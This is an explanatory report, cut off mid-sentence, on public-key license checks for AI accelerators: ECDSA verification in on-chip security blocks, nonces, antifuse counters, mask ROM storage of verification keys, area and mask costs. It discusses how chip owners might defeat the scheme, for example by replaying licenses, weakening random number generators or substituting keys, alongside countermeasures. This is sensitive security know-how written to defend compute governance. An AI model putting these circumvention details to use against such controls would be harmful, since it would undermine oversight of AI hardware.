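# Public-key license validation for AI accelerators: hardwired verification keys, off-device signing and the avoidance of on-chip secrets

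## Licensed AI chips and the cryptography behind them

Chip licensing is a proposed method of controlling AI hardware. Accelerators, the specialized chips that developers use to train and run large AI models, would work only while they had a valid license. Each license would be a digitally signed message allowing one chip a limited amount of computing or a limited running time. If the allowance ran out and no new license arrived, the chip would stop or drop to a small fraction of its speed. The authorizer, which decides which chips may run and signs their licenses, could be a national regulator, a chip maker or a group of governments.

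An authority that can enter a data center does not need chip licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, point out that once every chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Chips are harder to control in places that no inspector visits. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but its officials have no reliable way to tell who holds a chip after it leaves the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a local data center for inspectors to see, then sent them to China.

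Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 equaled that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used accelerator. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and the rest is inferred from smuggling that went undetected. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used government, trade and corporate records to trace three likely routes, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions.

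Smuggling is the best documented case, but licensing could also apply to stolen chips and to lawful owners who break a rule that took effect after they bought their hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons. Governments might then want to halt such work quickly, including on chips they no longer control.

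Whoever holds a chip can block a remote "off" command, because they control every path by which it could arrive. They can unplug the network cable and put the machine in a metal-lined room. Petrie notes that no reliable method exists for getting such a signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown locations. With a license that needs renewal, the chip starts in the "off" state and needs fresh permission to run, so an owner who blocks all messages only ensures that it stops. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal or handle that a train driver must keep pressed to keep the train moving.

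A chip with an unspent license keeps running until it has used up the allowance, so the authorizer cannot stop it at once, and an honest owner whose renewal comes late loses the use of the hardware. Shorter licenses let the authorizer act sooner but leave honest owners more exposed to delays. Licensing also has no effect on chips made without it. Hidden facilities are the hardest case for inspectors, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding them will be the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. A chip that requires a license would still stop when its allowance ran out, even if inspectors never found the building it was in.

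### From operating licenses to security blocks

The idea entered the policy debate in January 2024, when CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed "operating licenses" for data-center AI chips. A dedicated security module on each chip would tie the chip's functioning to a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, much as proprietary software needs a product key. The paper described this partly as an extension of existing products. The iPhone has hardware that keeps unauthorized applications off the device, and some firms already sold hardware under operating licenses. With Intel On Demand, for example, customers buy licenses that unlock extra functions of an Intel chip.

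Commercial licensing, however, faces much weaker attackers. A company that buys server chips from Intel has little reason to attack them in a laboratory, whereas a smuggler or a government might spend heavily to unlock thousands of accelerators. CNAS therefore warned that existing mechanisms would need hardening before anyone relied on them against well-resourced attackers with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms could reach adequate security with 18 months to four years of work.

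Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, as an update to firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. Petrie called the mechanism offline licensing, a name taken from earlier work by CNAS and RAND, a research institute. A license is a small signed file. Petrie's example allows one particular chip to run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the basic steps by which a chip's circuits advance, which is just under a week of continuous running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie thought firmware licensing could reach new and already-sold chips within a year, with sturdier hardware following in two to four years, and designed the license format to work with both.

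*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such scheme into three parts: the license itself, a meter that counts how much of the allowance the chip has used, and a throttling action that limits or stops the chip when the allowance is gone. An attacker needs to defeat only one of them, for example by forging licenses, freezing the meter or cutting the connection through which the throttling works. If the scheme runs in firmware on one small controller, an attacker can target all three parts there.

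To address that weakness, Petrie's 2025 design would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the accelerator. Each block independently checks licenses and controls a minor but necessary function, such as an addition or routing data between parts of the chip. When a block's allowance reaches zero, that function stops and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, and repeat the job on every chip. The stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a handful at great expense would not defeat it.

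The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, whose estimated size is based on a published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, at about four transistors per gate. The other main component, a random number generator, also has published precedents.

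This design still exists only on paper. Petrie calculated the size of the blocks from other people's circuits and listed attacks with countermeasures, but did not build a block or test one inside an accelerator. The paper says that significant engineering remains, including support from the leading accelerator designers and the difficult work of fitting thousands of extra blocks into a chip's physical layout.

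### How mature the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. It places hardware off-switches, with Petrie's as the most detailed example, under "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Licensing enforced by the hardware itself has the same rating, while licensing in the form of legal duties to report large training runs is rated currently deployable.

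Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so they would not reflect unpublished work inside a chip company. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari repeats the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four more years for the new chips to become widespread. By those estimates, a manufacturer that began in January 2027 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already include kill switches, firmware licensing or both.

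Two later projects come closer to working hardware, though neither is a prototype of Petrie's blocks. For a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) added an off-switch to the design code of two graphics processors. But that switch disables the chip only when it receives a command, which it authenticates with a stored secret key.

The stronger evidence comes from *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026). El-Hadedy built a gate between a processor and an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The gate holds back each computing job until it has verified that a separate authority approved that job and that nobody has used the approval before. In tests with a language model running on the device, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs, blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered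 or sent a second time, and added about ten microseconds to the start of a job. So hardware can withhold work by default, with little delay, even when the software submitting the work is malicious. The experiment does not cover the case that matters most for smuggled chips, because El-Hadedy excluded physical attacks and assumed that the gate's secret key stays secret.

No public prototype of an accelerator with Petrie's public-key blocks appears to exist as of December 2026. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described the CNAS operating license as a proposal.

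### Signatures, nonces and permanent memory

A license is useful only if nobody except the authorizer can make one. Two standard cryptographic methods can check where a message came from, but they require the chip to store very different things.

In shared-key authentication, the sender and the receiver hold the same secret key. The sender combines the key with the message to compute a short check value, called a tag, and attaches it. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and compares the two. El-Hadedy's gate uses this method, which is fast and compact, but the key that lets the receiver check a tag also lets it produce one.

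A public-key signature separates the two abilities. The authorizer has a pair of mathematically related keys: a private signing key, which creates signatures, and a public verification key, which can only check them. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a widely deployed signature method based on elliptic curves. The signing key is a very large random number *d*. The verification key is a point *Q* on the curve, which the authorizer finds by adding a fixed, publicly known point *G* to itself *d* times:

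*Q* = *dG*

A computer can get from *d* to *Q* quickly by repeated doubling. Going back from *Q* to *d* is hard, and the method's security depends on nobody being able to do it in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could, so Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use other methods, including shared keys.

The authorizer signs a hash of the license text. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single digit of the message gives a very different hash, and finding two messages with the same hash should be infeasible. The chip hashes the license it has received and checks the signature against the result. If an owner edits a genuine license to read 10<sup>18</sup> cycles instead of 10<sup>15</sup>, the hash changes and the check fails.

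A chip that checks a shared password must store the password, and anyone who extracts it can use it. Checking a digital signature avoids this problem because the chip stores only a public verification key.

A valid signature shows who made a license but not whether the license is new. An owner could save one genuine license and submit it to the chip every week, which is called a replay attack. The usual defense is a nonce, a number used once. In Petrie's 2025 design, each block generates a random 128-bit nonce and accepts only a license that the authorizer has signed for that nonce. The next request uses a different nonce, so the block rejects the old license. The nonce can be sent unencrypted because it only needs to be different each time.

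The verification key must also be stored permanently on the chip. Rewritable memory is a poor choice because an owner might write a different key into it. Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents are built into the masks, the patterns the factory uses to print the chip's circuits. Every chip made from one set of masks has the same contents, and changing them requires new masks. Mask ROM therefore suits a public key shared by a whole production run, but it can't hold a value that must differ from chip to chip.

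Manufacturers store values that differ from chip to chip in fuses and antifuses, one-time-programmable elements that each record one bit. A fuse starts as a conducting link that a strong current breaks, while an antifuse starts as an open circuit that a high voltage makes permanently conductive. Manufacturers can use either kind to write keys, serial numbers and settings into a finished chip, a step called provisioning. Because someone could write the wrong key during this step, by accident or on purpose, Petrie prefers mask ROM for the verification key.

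A shared key stored on a chip needs both secrecy, meaning that unauthorized people cannot read it, and integrity, meaning that they cannot change it. A verification key needs only integrity. An attacker gains nothing by reading it, but one who replaces it with a key of their own can sign as many licenses as they like. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for storing the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. The signing key does need secrecy, but it never has to be near the accelerator.

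Petrie's main design combines three choices: the verification key is fixed in the chip's circuitry, licenses are signed off the device, and the chip stores no secret. A design can make some of these choices without the others. The 2024 firmware scheme also kept the signing key with the regulator, but it put the verification key in updatable software. A chip can also check licenses with a public key while holding a secret for another purpose, such as proving its identity.

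## How a chip requests and checks a license

In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance in every security block starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the owner has to get a license for each block before the chip can do useful work.

Each block first generates a random nonce. Other logic on the chip, perhaps one of the small processors that Nvidia already builds into its accelerators, collects the nonces and passes them to the owner's computer, which sends them to the authorizer. If the authorizer approves the request, it signs one license for each nonce. The licenses come back by the same route, and the chip's internal logic delivers each one to the block that generated the matching nonce. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.

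From then on, every operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops again when the allowance reaches zero. The block's function can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1.

The design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the network, the owner's computer and the processor that collects the nonces. An owner who controls all three still gains nothing by interfering with a license. An altered license fails the signature check, a license sent to a different block does not match that block's nonce, and if the owner withholds the license, the allowance runs out. Ordinary components can therefore carry the messages, and a fault in them can at worst leave an honest owner without a license.

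### What the allowance measures

Because the allowance resets to zero at power-on, an owner who shuts a machine down for repairs loses whatever was left and needs new licenses before restarting. This is inconvenient, but it lets the block keep the allowance in ordinary volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, so an attacker has no stored value to save and put back later.

The allowance counts operations, whereas the license in the 2024 firmware scheme counted clock cycles, which pass even when the chip is idle. A block that performed one operation per cycle at 1.7 GHz would use about 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a day, which fits in a 48-bit counter. An idle chip would use almost none, so its allowance could last for months if the chip stayed powered.

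Owners could stockpile allowance, because each valid license adds to it and Petrie's rules set no upper limit on the total. If each license covers half a day of work at full speed and the authorizer issues two a day, a chip running at half speed for 100 days would save up enough for another 50 days at full speed, and the authorizer could not take that back. A simple remedy would be to set a maximum allowance, above which the block refuses further licenses.

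Each block also keeps its own count. A block on a busy data path uses up its allowance sooner than one on a quiet path. Because each block controls something the chip needs, the first to reach zero can spoil the whole computation, so the owner has to renew the license before the busiest block runs out.

### The signature check

A license carries an ECDSA signature, which is a pair of whole numbers, *r* and *s*. The authorizer makes them with the signing key *d*, and the block checks them with the verification key *Q* = *dG*. Both sides also know *n*, the smallest number of copies of *G* that add up to the "point at infinity", which acts as the zero of the curve. All arithmetic except point addition is modulo *n*, so only the remainder after dividing by *n* counts. The inverse of *s*, written *s*<sup>−1</sup>, is the number whose product with *s* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*.

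To sign, the authorizer hashes the license and turns the hash into a whole number *e*. It then picks a secret random number *k*, computes the point *R* = *kG*, and sets

*r* = the *x*-coordinate of *R*, modulo *n*

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*e* + *rd*) modulo *n*

The Digital Signature Standard of NIST, the US standards agency, specifies how to check the result. In the security block the steps would be:

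1. Reject the license unless *r* and *s* are both between 1 and *n* − 1.
2. Hash the license to get *e*.
3. Compute *w* = *s*<sup>−1</sup> modulo *n*.
4. Compute *u*₁ = *ew* and *u*₂ = *rw*, both modulo *n*.
5. Compute the point *u*₁*G* + *u*₂*Q*, and reject the license if this is the point at infinity.
6. Accept the license if the *x*-coordinate of that point, modulo *n*, equals *r*. Otherwise reject it.

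The check works because the signing equation rearranges to *k* = *w*(*e* + *rd*) = *u*₁ + *u*₂*d*. Since *Q* is *dG*, the sum *u*₁*G* + *u*₂*Q* equals (*u*₁ + *u*₂*d*)*G*, which is *kG*. The block therefore computes the authorizer's point *R* without access to *k* or *d*.

Leaving out the two early rejections could let an attacker get any license accepted by submitting *r* = 0 and *s* = 0. A common way to compute the inverse of *s* is to raise it to the power *n* − 2. If *s* is zero, this gives zero, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also zero and the result is the point at infinity. Some circuits would represent that point with an *x*-coordinate of zero, which would match *r* in the last step.

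The standard also requires assurance that the curve's parameters are valid before anyone relies on a signature, and it recommends checking the public key. If the key is fixed in the circuitry, the designers could make both checks once, before manufacture.

### A worked example

A real curve uses numbers of about 77 digits, but a tiny one has the same structure. Take the curve

*y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, modulo 17

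with *G* = (5, 1) and *n* = 19. Let the signing key be *d* = 7, so the verification key is *Q* = 7*G* = (0, 6).

Suppose a license hashes to *e* = 10 and the authorizer picks *k* = 5. The point 5*G* is (9, 16), so *r* = 9. The inverse of 5 modulo 19 is 4, because 5 × 4 = 20, one more than 19. Then 4 × (10 + 9 × 7) = 292, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 19, so *s* = 7. The signature is (9, 7).

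The block receives the license and the signature. Both numbers are between 1 and 18, so it continues:

*w* = 7<sup>−1</sup> = 11, because 7 × 11 = 77 = 4 × 19 + 1

*u*₁ = 10 × 11 = 110, which leaves 15

*u*₂ = 9 × 11 = 99, which leaves 4

15*G* + 4*Q* = (3, 16) + (7, 6) = (9, 16)

This is the authorizer's point 5*G*. Its *x*-coordinate is 9, the same as *r*, and the block accepts the license.

Suppose the owner edits the license to allow more work, and the new text hashes to *e* = 11. The signature is unchanged, so *w* and *u*₂ are still 11 and 4, but *u*₁ becomes 121, which reduces to 7. The block computes 7*G* + 4*Q* = (0, 6) + (7, 6) = (10, 11), which is 16*G*. The *x*-coordinate, 10, does not match *r*, which is 9, so the block rejects the license.

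On a curve this small, the owner could pass the check by trying other license texts. A license that hashed to 16 would also pass, because it leads to 14*G* = (9, 1), which has the same *x*-coordinate as 5*G*. Two of the 19 possible hash values are therefore acceptable. With *n* near 2<sup>256</sup>, it would be two out of roughly 10<sup>77</sup>.

The authorizer must guard *k* as carefully as the signing key *d*. In the same example, anyone who learned that *k* was 5 could rearrange the signing equation to get *d* = (7 × 5 − 10) × 9<sup>−1</sup> = 7 and then sign licenses at will. But *k* never leaves the authorizer, and the block needs no secret number to check a signature.

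Hashing is just as necessary, because without it a forger could work backward from the end of the check. Choosing *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 1 gives the point *G* + *Q* = (13, 7), from which the forger can derive a valid signature, (13, 13), for *e* = 13 without knowing *d*. But the forger cannot choose *e* and would still have to find a license with that hash, which is infeasible for a full-length hash. A block must therefore compute hashes as well as curve points, and an estimate of its size has to include both.

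### Random nonces and reused licenses

The signature has to cover the nonce. If licenses can allow different amounts of work, the signature also has to cover the amount, or an owner could change it.

Each request uses a new nonce, so an old license could work again only if the same nonce were drawn again by chance, either by the same block or by another with the same verification key. Petrie estimates that for a fleet that has already used 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier license is about 10<sup>−25</sup>.

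That total contains an arithmetic slip. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day for five years:

10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses

There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible nonces, so the chance of a match is about 10<sup>−26</sup>, a tenth of the paper's figure. The printed total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to estimate the area, but a match is extremely unlikely in either case.

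An attacker could, however, restart the chip or request new nonces repeatedly, hoping for one that matches a saved license. Suppose an attacker had collected every license ever issued to the fleet and held 10,000 chips, the scale of misuse that Petrie's design is meant to prevent. If each of the chips' ten million blocks drew a million nonces a second for five years, the total would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> draws. The chance of even one match would be about 1 in 60,000, and a match would unlock one block for the length of one license. To use a chip, the attacker would need matches in most of its blocks during the same session, because restarting the chip clears the allowances.

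These figures hold only if the nonces are unpredictable. Petrie would generate them with ring oscillators, loops of logic gates that keep switching back and forth because they have no stable state. Small amounts of electrical noise shift the timing of each switch, and sampling the loop turns those shifts into random bits. One published design needs only about 70 transistors.

But if an attacker interfered with the generator until only 30 of the 128 bits still varied, about a billion nonces would remain, and a block drawing a million a second would return to a saved one after about 18 minutes on average. As a defense, Petrie suggests combining several random sources with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The combined bit stays unpredictable as long as at least one source is unpredictable and independent of the others.

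### Counting licenses instead

Petrie proposes that some blocks work without a random number generator, because it is hard to verify that one is sound. Such a block would build its nonce from a permanent, unique ID and a count of the licenses it has used. Block 5,021 might request a license for "5021, 312" and, after using it, request one for "5021, 313". Neither the ID nor the count has to be secret. But two blocks with the same ID could share licenses, so whoever writes the IDs into the chips has to avoid duplicates.

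The count has to survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to lower it. Antifuses meet both conditions because they keep their state permanently and change in only one direction. That one-way change also means they cannot hold an ordinary binary counter, in which digits keep returning to zero. The block instead makes one more antifuse conductive for each license, like a tally. Daily licenses for five years would use 1,825 antifuses, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000.

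The tally limits how long a chip can last. At two licenses a day, the rate in the random-nonce estimate, each block would need 3,650 antifuses for five years. Each restart also uses one, because it resets the allowance to zero and the block needs a new license. Once the last antifuse is conductive, the block has no new nonces and cannot be licensed again. Even at one license a day, a chip with 1,000 of these blocks would need about two million antifuses for five years.

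Writing an antifuse also takes a higher voltage than the rest of the circuit uses. Petrie expects groups of blocks to share a charge pump, the circuit that produces this voltage, and warns that an attacker might disable it. The tally would then stop advancing, and the block would keep presenting the same nonce. If the block still increased its allowance, the owner could reuse one license indefinitely. A careful design would write the antifuse first, read it back, and increase the allowance only if the write had succeeded.

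Counters do have an advantage over random nonces in data centers deliberately cut off from outside networks. Petrie puts the nonces leaving a chip at about 10 kilobytes per request and notes that operators may worry about data leaking out with them. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Stolen data could be encrypted and sent in place of random nonces, and an inspector could not tell the difference. A counter's next value is predictable, so an inspector could confirm that the message contained nothing else. An authorizer that kept its own records could also sign the next license without receiving a request, so the data center would need only incoming messages.

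Petrie suggests using both kinds of block on the same chip. An attacker who gained control of the random number generators would still have to get past the blocks with counters, and one who disabled the charge pumps would still have to get past those with random nonces.

### The size of a block

Petrie's estimate that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100 depends on fitting the signature check into about 9,000 gates. A gate here is a unit of area, the size of a simple four-transistor logic gate.

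The 9,000 gates come from a processor for very small devices. Wenger and Hutter (2011) reported in *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* that it has a total of 8,958 gates and takes 285,000 clock cycles for one point multiplication, the operation that turns *G* into *kG*. Point multiplication is the hardest part of checking a signature, but an ECDSA check needs two of them, *u*₁*G* and *u*₂*Q*, along with a hash, an inverse and the final comparison.

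*Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) reports the resources needed for the full check. Wenger and Hutter designed similar processors for two types of curve. One type uses ordinary arithmetic modulo a prime number, as in the worked example. The other uses binary-field arithmetic, in which additions never carry a digit, so the circuits can be simpler. The totals for verification include memory and the SHA-1 hash function, which runs on the same small processor.

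| Task | Curve | Gates | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point multiplication (the processor Petrie cites) | 163-bit binary | 8,958 | 285,000 |
| One point multiplication | 191-bit binary | 9,301 | 399,635 |
| One point multiplication | 192-bit prime | 11,579 | 1,312,616 |
| Full ECDSA verification | 191-bit binary | 16,618 | 892,124 |
| Full ECDSA verification | 192-bit prime | 15,747 | 1,417,422 |

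In these designs, 9,000 gates are not enough for the whole check. At 15,747 gates, verification alone would need about 63,000 transistors per block, and 10,000 blocks would take up 0.8% of an H100. The random number generator, the allowance counter and the function the block controls would add comparatively little.

Those curves are also too weak for a new system. A curve has a security strength of *b* bits if the best known attack takes about 2<sup>*b*</sup> steps. According to NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023), this strength is about half the length of *n* in bits. The curve behind the 9,000-gate figure therefore has a strength of about 80 bits, and the 192-bit prime curve about 96. The weakest curves that NIST recommends offer 112 bits. NIST no longer permits new signatures on the 192-bit prime curve and has deprecated binary curves of every length. A US regulator would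 more likely choose a 256-bit prime curve, which has a strength of 128 bits.

Based on the published numbers, a rough estimate for such a curve is 17,000 to 23,000 gates, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.9% to 1.2% of an H100. The processor core could stay at about 4,100 gates, while the working memory would grow by a third, to about 5,500. The program memory, now 7,600 gates, might stay close to that size or grow to about 13,500, because Wenger and Hutter wrote out most of the arithmetic step by step instead of using loops. Replacing SHA-1, which attackers have broken, with a stronger hash function would add somewhat to the total.

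This is about twice Petrie's estimate, but still a small part of the chip. A designer could use fewer blocks if necessary, since 1,000 would need only about 0.1%. Several neighboring blocks could also save space by sharing one copy of the program memory, which makes up nearly half of the 192-bit prime verifier and would be identical in every block. But an attacker who damaged or altered that copy would affect every block that shared it, which works against the reason for having thousands of independent blocks.

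Besides taking up area, extra logic delays the signals that pass through it, and signals on a chip have to arrive within a fixed fraction of a nanosecond. Petrie therefore suggests placing the blocks where signals would still arrive on time. Almost any necessary function will do, so designers would have many places to choose from.

### The time a check takes

Wenger and Hutter's verifier for the 192-bit prime curve needs about 1.4 million clock cycles, which take 14 milliseconds at 100 MHz or 1.4 milliseconds at 1 GHz. Verifying a signature takes only 2% longer than making one, even though it involves two point multiplications, because the processor computes them together. It goes through the binary digits of *u*₁ and *u*₂ side by side and performs each doubling once for both.

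A 256-bit curve would take about 2.4 times as long, for two reasons. Its numbers are a third longer, so each multiplication of two numbers takes about 1.8 times as many steps, and there are a third more digits to go through. The total would be about 3.4 million cycles, or 34 milliseconds at the slower clock speed.

Even much slower hardware would be acceptable for a block that renewed its license twice a day, because it could check the new license while still using the old allowance. In *A Lightweight ATmega-based Application-Specific Instruction-Set Processor for Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Wenger (2013) ran point multiplication as software on a processor modeled on a common microcontroller, and it took between 0.7 and 2.6 seconds.

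Every block has its own checking circuit, so 10,000 blocks can verify their licenses in parallel, as quickly as one block could. But the authorizer has to produce a separate signature for every block at each renewal.

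## Verification keys fixed in mask ROM

To hardwire a verification key, engineers first include it as a constant in the hardware description language code for the chip's circuits. On a 256-bit curve, the key is a point with two 256-bit coordinates, so the constant is 512 bits long. Design software turns the code into a network of gates and then into a layout, which shows where every transistor and wire will go.

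A mask maker copies each layer of the layout onto a photomask, a plate that acts as a stencil for light. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a 2022 article on chip development costs in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that the most advanced chips need more than 60 layers, each with its own mask. The factory projects each mask repeatedly across a silicon wafer, so every die, the piece of silicon that becomes one chip, receives the same pattern. In Petrie's design each block holds its own copy of the key, so a die with 10,000 blocks would carry 10,000 copies.

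The constant can be stored in a ROM array or merged into the logic. A ROM array stores each bit as the presence or absence of a connection where a row and a column cross, and the block reads the array like any other memory. To merge the constant into the logic, the design software permanently ties a wire to the supply voltage for each 1 or to ground for each 0, then simplifies the gates around it. For example, the software can delete an AND gate with one input fixed at 0, because that gate always outputs 0.

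Merging a fixed value into the logic that uses it can save a lot of space. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator with a language model's weights fixed in its wiring. A circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit number needs 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a general 4-bit multiplier. A signature checker would gain less if, like Wenger and Hutter's processors, it used the same arithmetic circuits for every number. For such a checker, storing the key in an array is simpler. An array also makes the key easier for an inspector to read, but easier for an attacker to find and change, than merging, which scatters the key among other gates.

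### Errors before fabrication

A key in mask ROM is present as soon as the die is finished, which avoids the later writing step that worries Petrie. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of an open-source design for security chips, stores up to eight public keys in mask ROM. Each piece of startup software comes with a public key attached, but anyone can sign software with their own key, so the chip accepts only keys that are also in its ROM. Some of those keys are for testing and work only while the chip is in a testing or repair state.

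Hardwiring the key moves the risk to the design stage, where a single mistake affects every chip. Petrie expects accelerator designers to add security blocks from outside suppliers, as they do with other ready-made circuits, so the key could pass through the supplier, the designer and the mask maker before it reaches the factory.

Accidental errors in the key should be easy to catch. A valid key has to satisfy the equation of the curve. On the small curve used earlier, the key (0, 6) passes because 6² = 36 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17, and the other side of the equation, 0³ + 2 × 0 + 2, is also 2. A mistyped (0, 7) fails because 49 leaves a remainder of 15. A better test is to simulate a block before anyone makes the masks and have the authorizer sign a license for it. If the simulated block accepts the license, it has the authorizer's key.

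The same test would reveal that a saboteur had replaced the key, because the block would reject the genuine license. Adding a second key would be harder to detect, because the block would then accept both genuine and forged licenses and would pass any test that used only genuine licenses.

Petrie's most demanding threat model includes governments that take part in designing or manufacturing the chips. Having thousands of blocks gives no protection against sabotage at that stage, because one edit to the block's design would appear in every block on every chip. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on each chip, which would force a saboteur to alter most of them.

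Auditors also have to check the version that goes into production, because chips often go through many versions and each revision could correct a bad key or insert one after an audit. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of chip engineers, only 5% of those working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024. SemiAnalysis counted 12 versions of one Intel server chip, Sapphire Rapids, before it was ready to ship in volume.

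### The cost and delay of a new mask

Correcting a hardwired key takes at least one new mask. SemiAnalysis put the price of a complete mask set at more than $10 million for 7-nanometer chips and around $40 million for 3-nanometer chips. Liu and colleagues estimate about $30 million at 5 nanometers, the generation in which they place the H100.

Changing the key need not mean replacing the whole set of masks. Liu and colleagues confined a model's weights to a few upper wiring layers, so that 16 different chips could share 60 of their 70 masks. By their estimate, this reduces the cost of masks for all 16 chips from $480 million to $65 million. Changing the weights later would require $37 million of new masks, or about $2.3 million per chip for the ten masks it does not share.

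At that rate, changing a key stored in a single upper layer would cost roughly $230,000. The lowest layers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest details, and Liu and colleagues say EUV masks cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones, so the same change there would cost perhaps $1.2 million to $1.8 million. If the designers had merged the key into the logic, changing it could mean rearranging the gates and making new masks for many layers.

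For a successful accelerator these are modest amounts. Liu and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so ten new upper-layer masks would cost as much as 77 H100s. Chips already made with the wrong key would be a much larger loss, because nobody could repair them. At the same price, 10,000 ruined chips would mean $300 million in lost sales. Wafers still in production might be saved if they had not yet reached the layer that holds the key.

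The delay may matter more than the cost of the masks. SemiAnalysis says a revision takes a few months because the manufacturer has to make the masks, run new wafers through the factory and package the chips. Making a mask is a small part of that time. Each mask in the 7-to-11-nanometer range took an average of 11 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019).

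Accelerators have already had delays of this kind, though not because of keys. In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed a mask for its Blackwell chips to increase the share that worked. Oreskovic (2024), in *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*, cites a press report that a design flaw would delay shipments by three months or more, although Nvidia's chief executive said the chip's functions had not needed to change. In 2026 the memory maker SK Hynix had to revise a die in the memory stacks for Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, quotes an analyst as saying that memory problems had pushed mass production from June to September.

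A company that plans for revisions can revise mask ROM somewhat faster. Taalas, a startup that stores AI models in mask ROM, changes two metal layers to put a new model on its chip. It can go from a finished model to working cards in two months, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). A verification key is much smaller than a model, but the wafers would still have to go through the remaining production steps.

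The damage from a bad key depends mainly on when someone finds it. If engineers find it in the first samples, they can probably correct it in a revision they were going to make anyway. If they find it during mass production, the manufacturer could lose months of output.

### Reading and auditing the key

Anyone with the right laboratory equipment who is willing to destroy a chip can read its mask ROM. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The attacker strips the chip down to the layer that holds the data, photographs that layer through an optical or electron microscope, and uses image-recognition software to turn the pictures into bits. Video game archivists do this on a large scale to preserve old games, using freely available software. Recent accelerators have much finer features than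 those old chips, so reading them would take better equipment.

Mask ROM is a poor place for a secret, because an attacker who read a shared key from one chip would have it for the whole production run. A verification key doesn't carry this risk because it is public.

Inspectors can use the same method to check that a chip contains the published key. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the manufactured chips. Inspectors would need to read only a few of the 10,000 copies of the key on each sampled chip, because a substitution would be useful only if it affected most of the blocks. If at least half the blocks had the wrong key, the chance that 20 blocks picked at random would all have the right one would be less than one in a million.

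The number of chips to examine depends on how the substitution happened. If someone altered the only set of masks, every chip has the wrong key and examining one will reveal it. But a factory could use a second set for part of the run, and high-volume production may need replacement masks anyway because masks wear out.

If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips misses all of them is about

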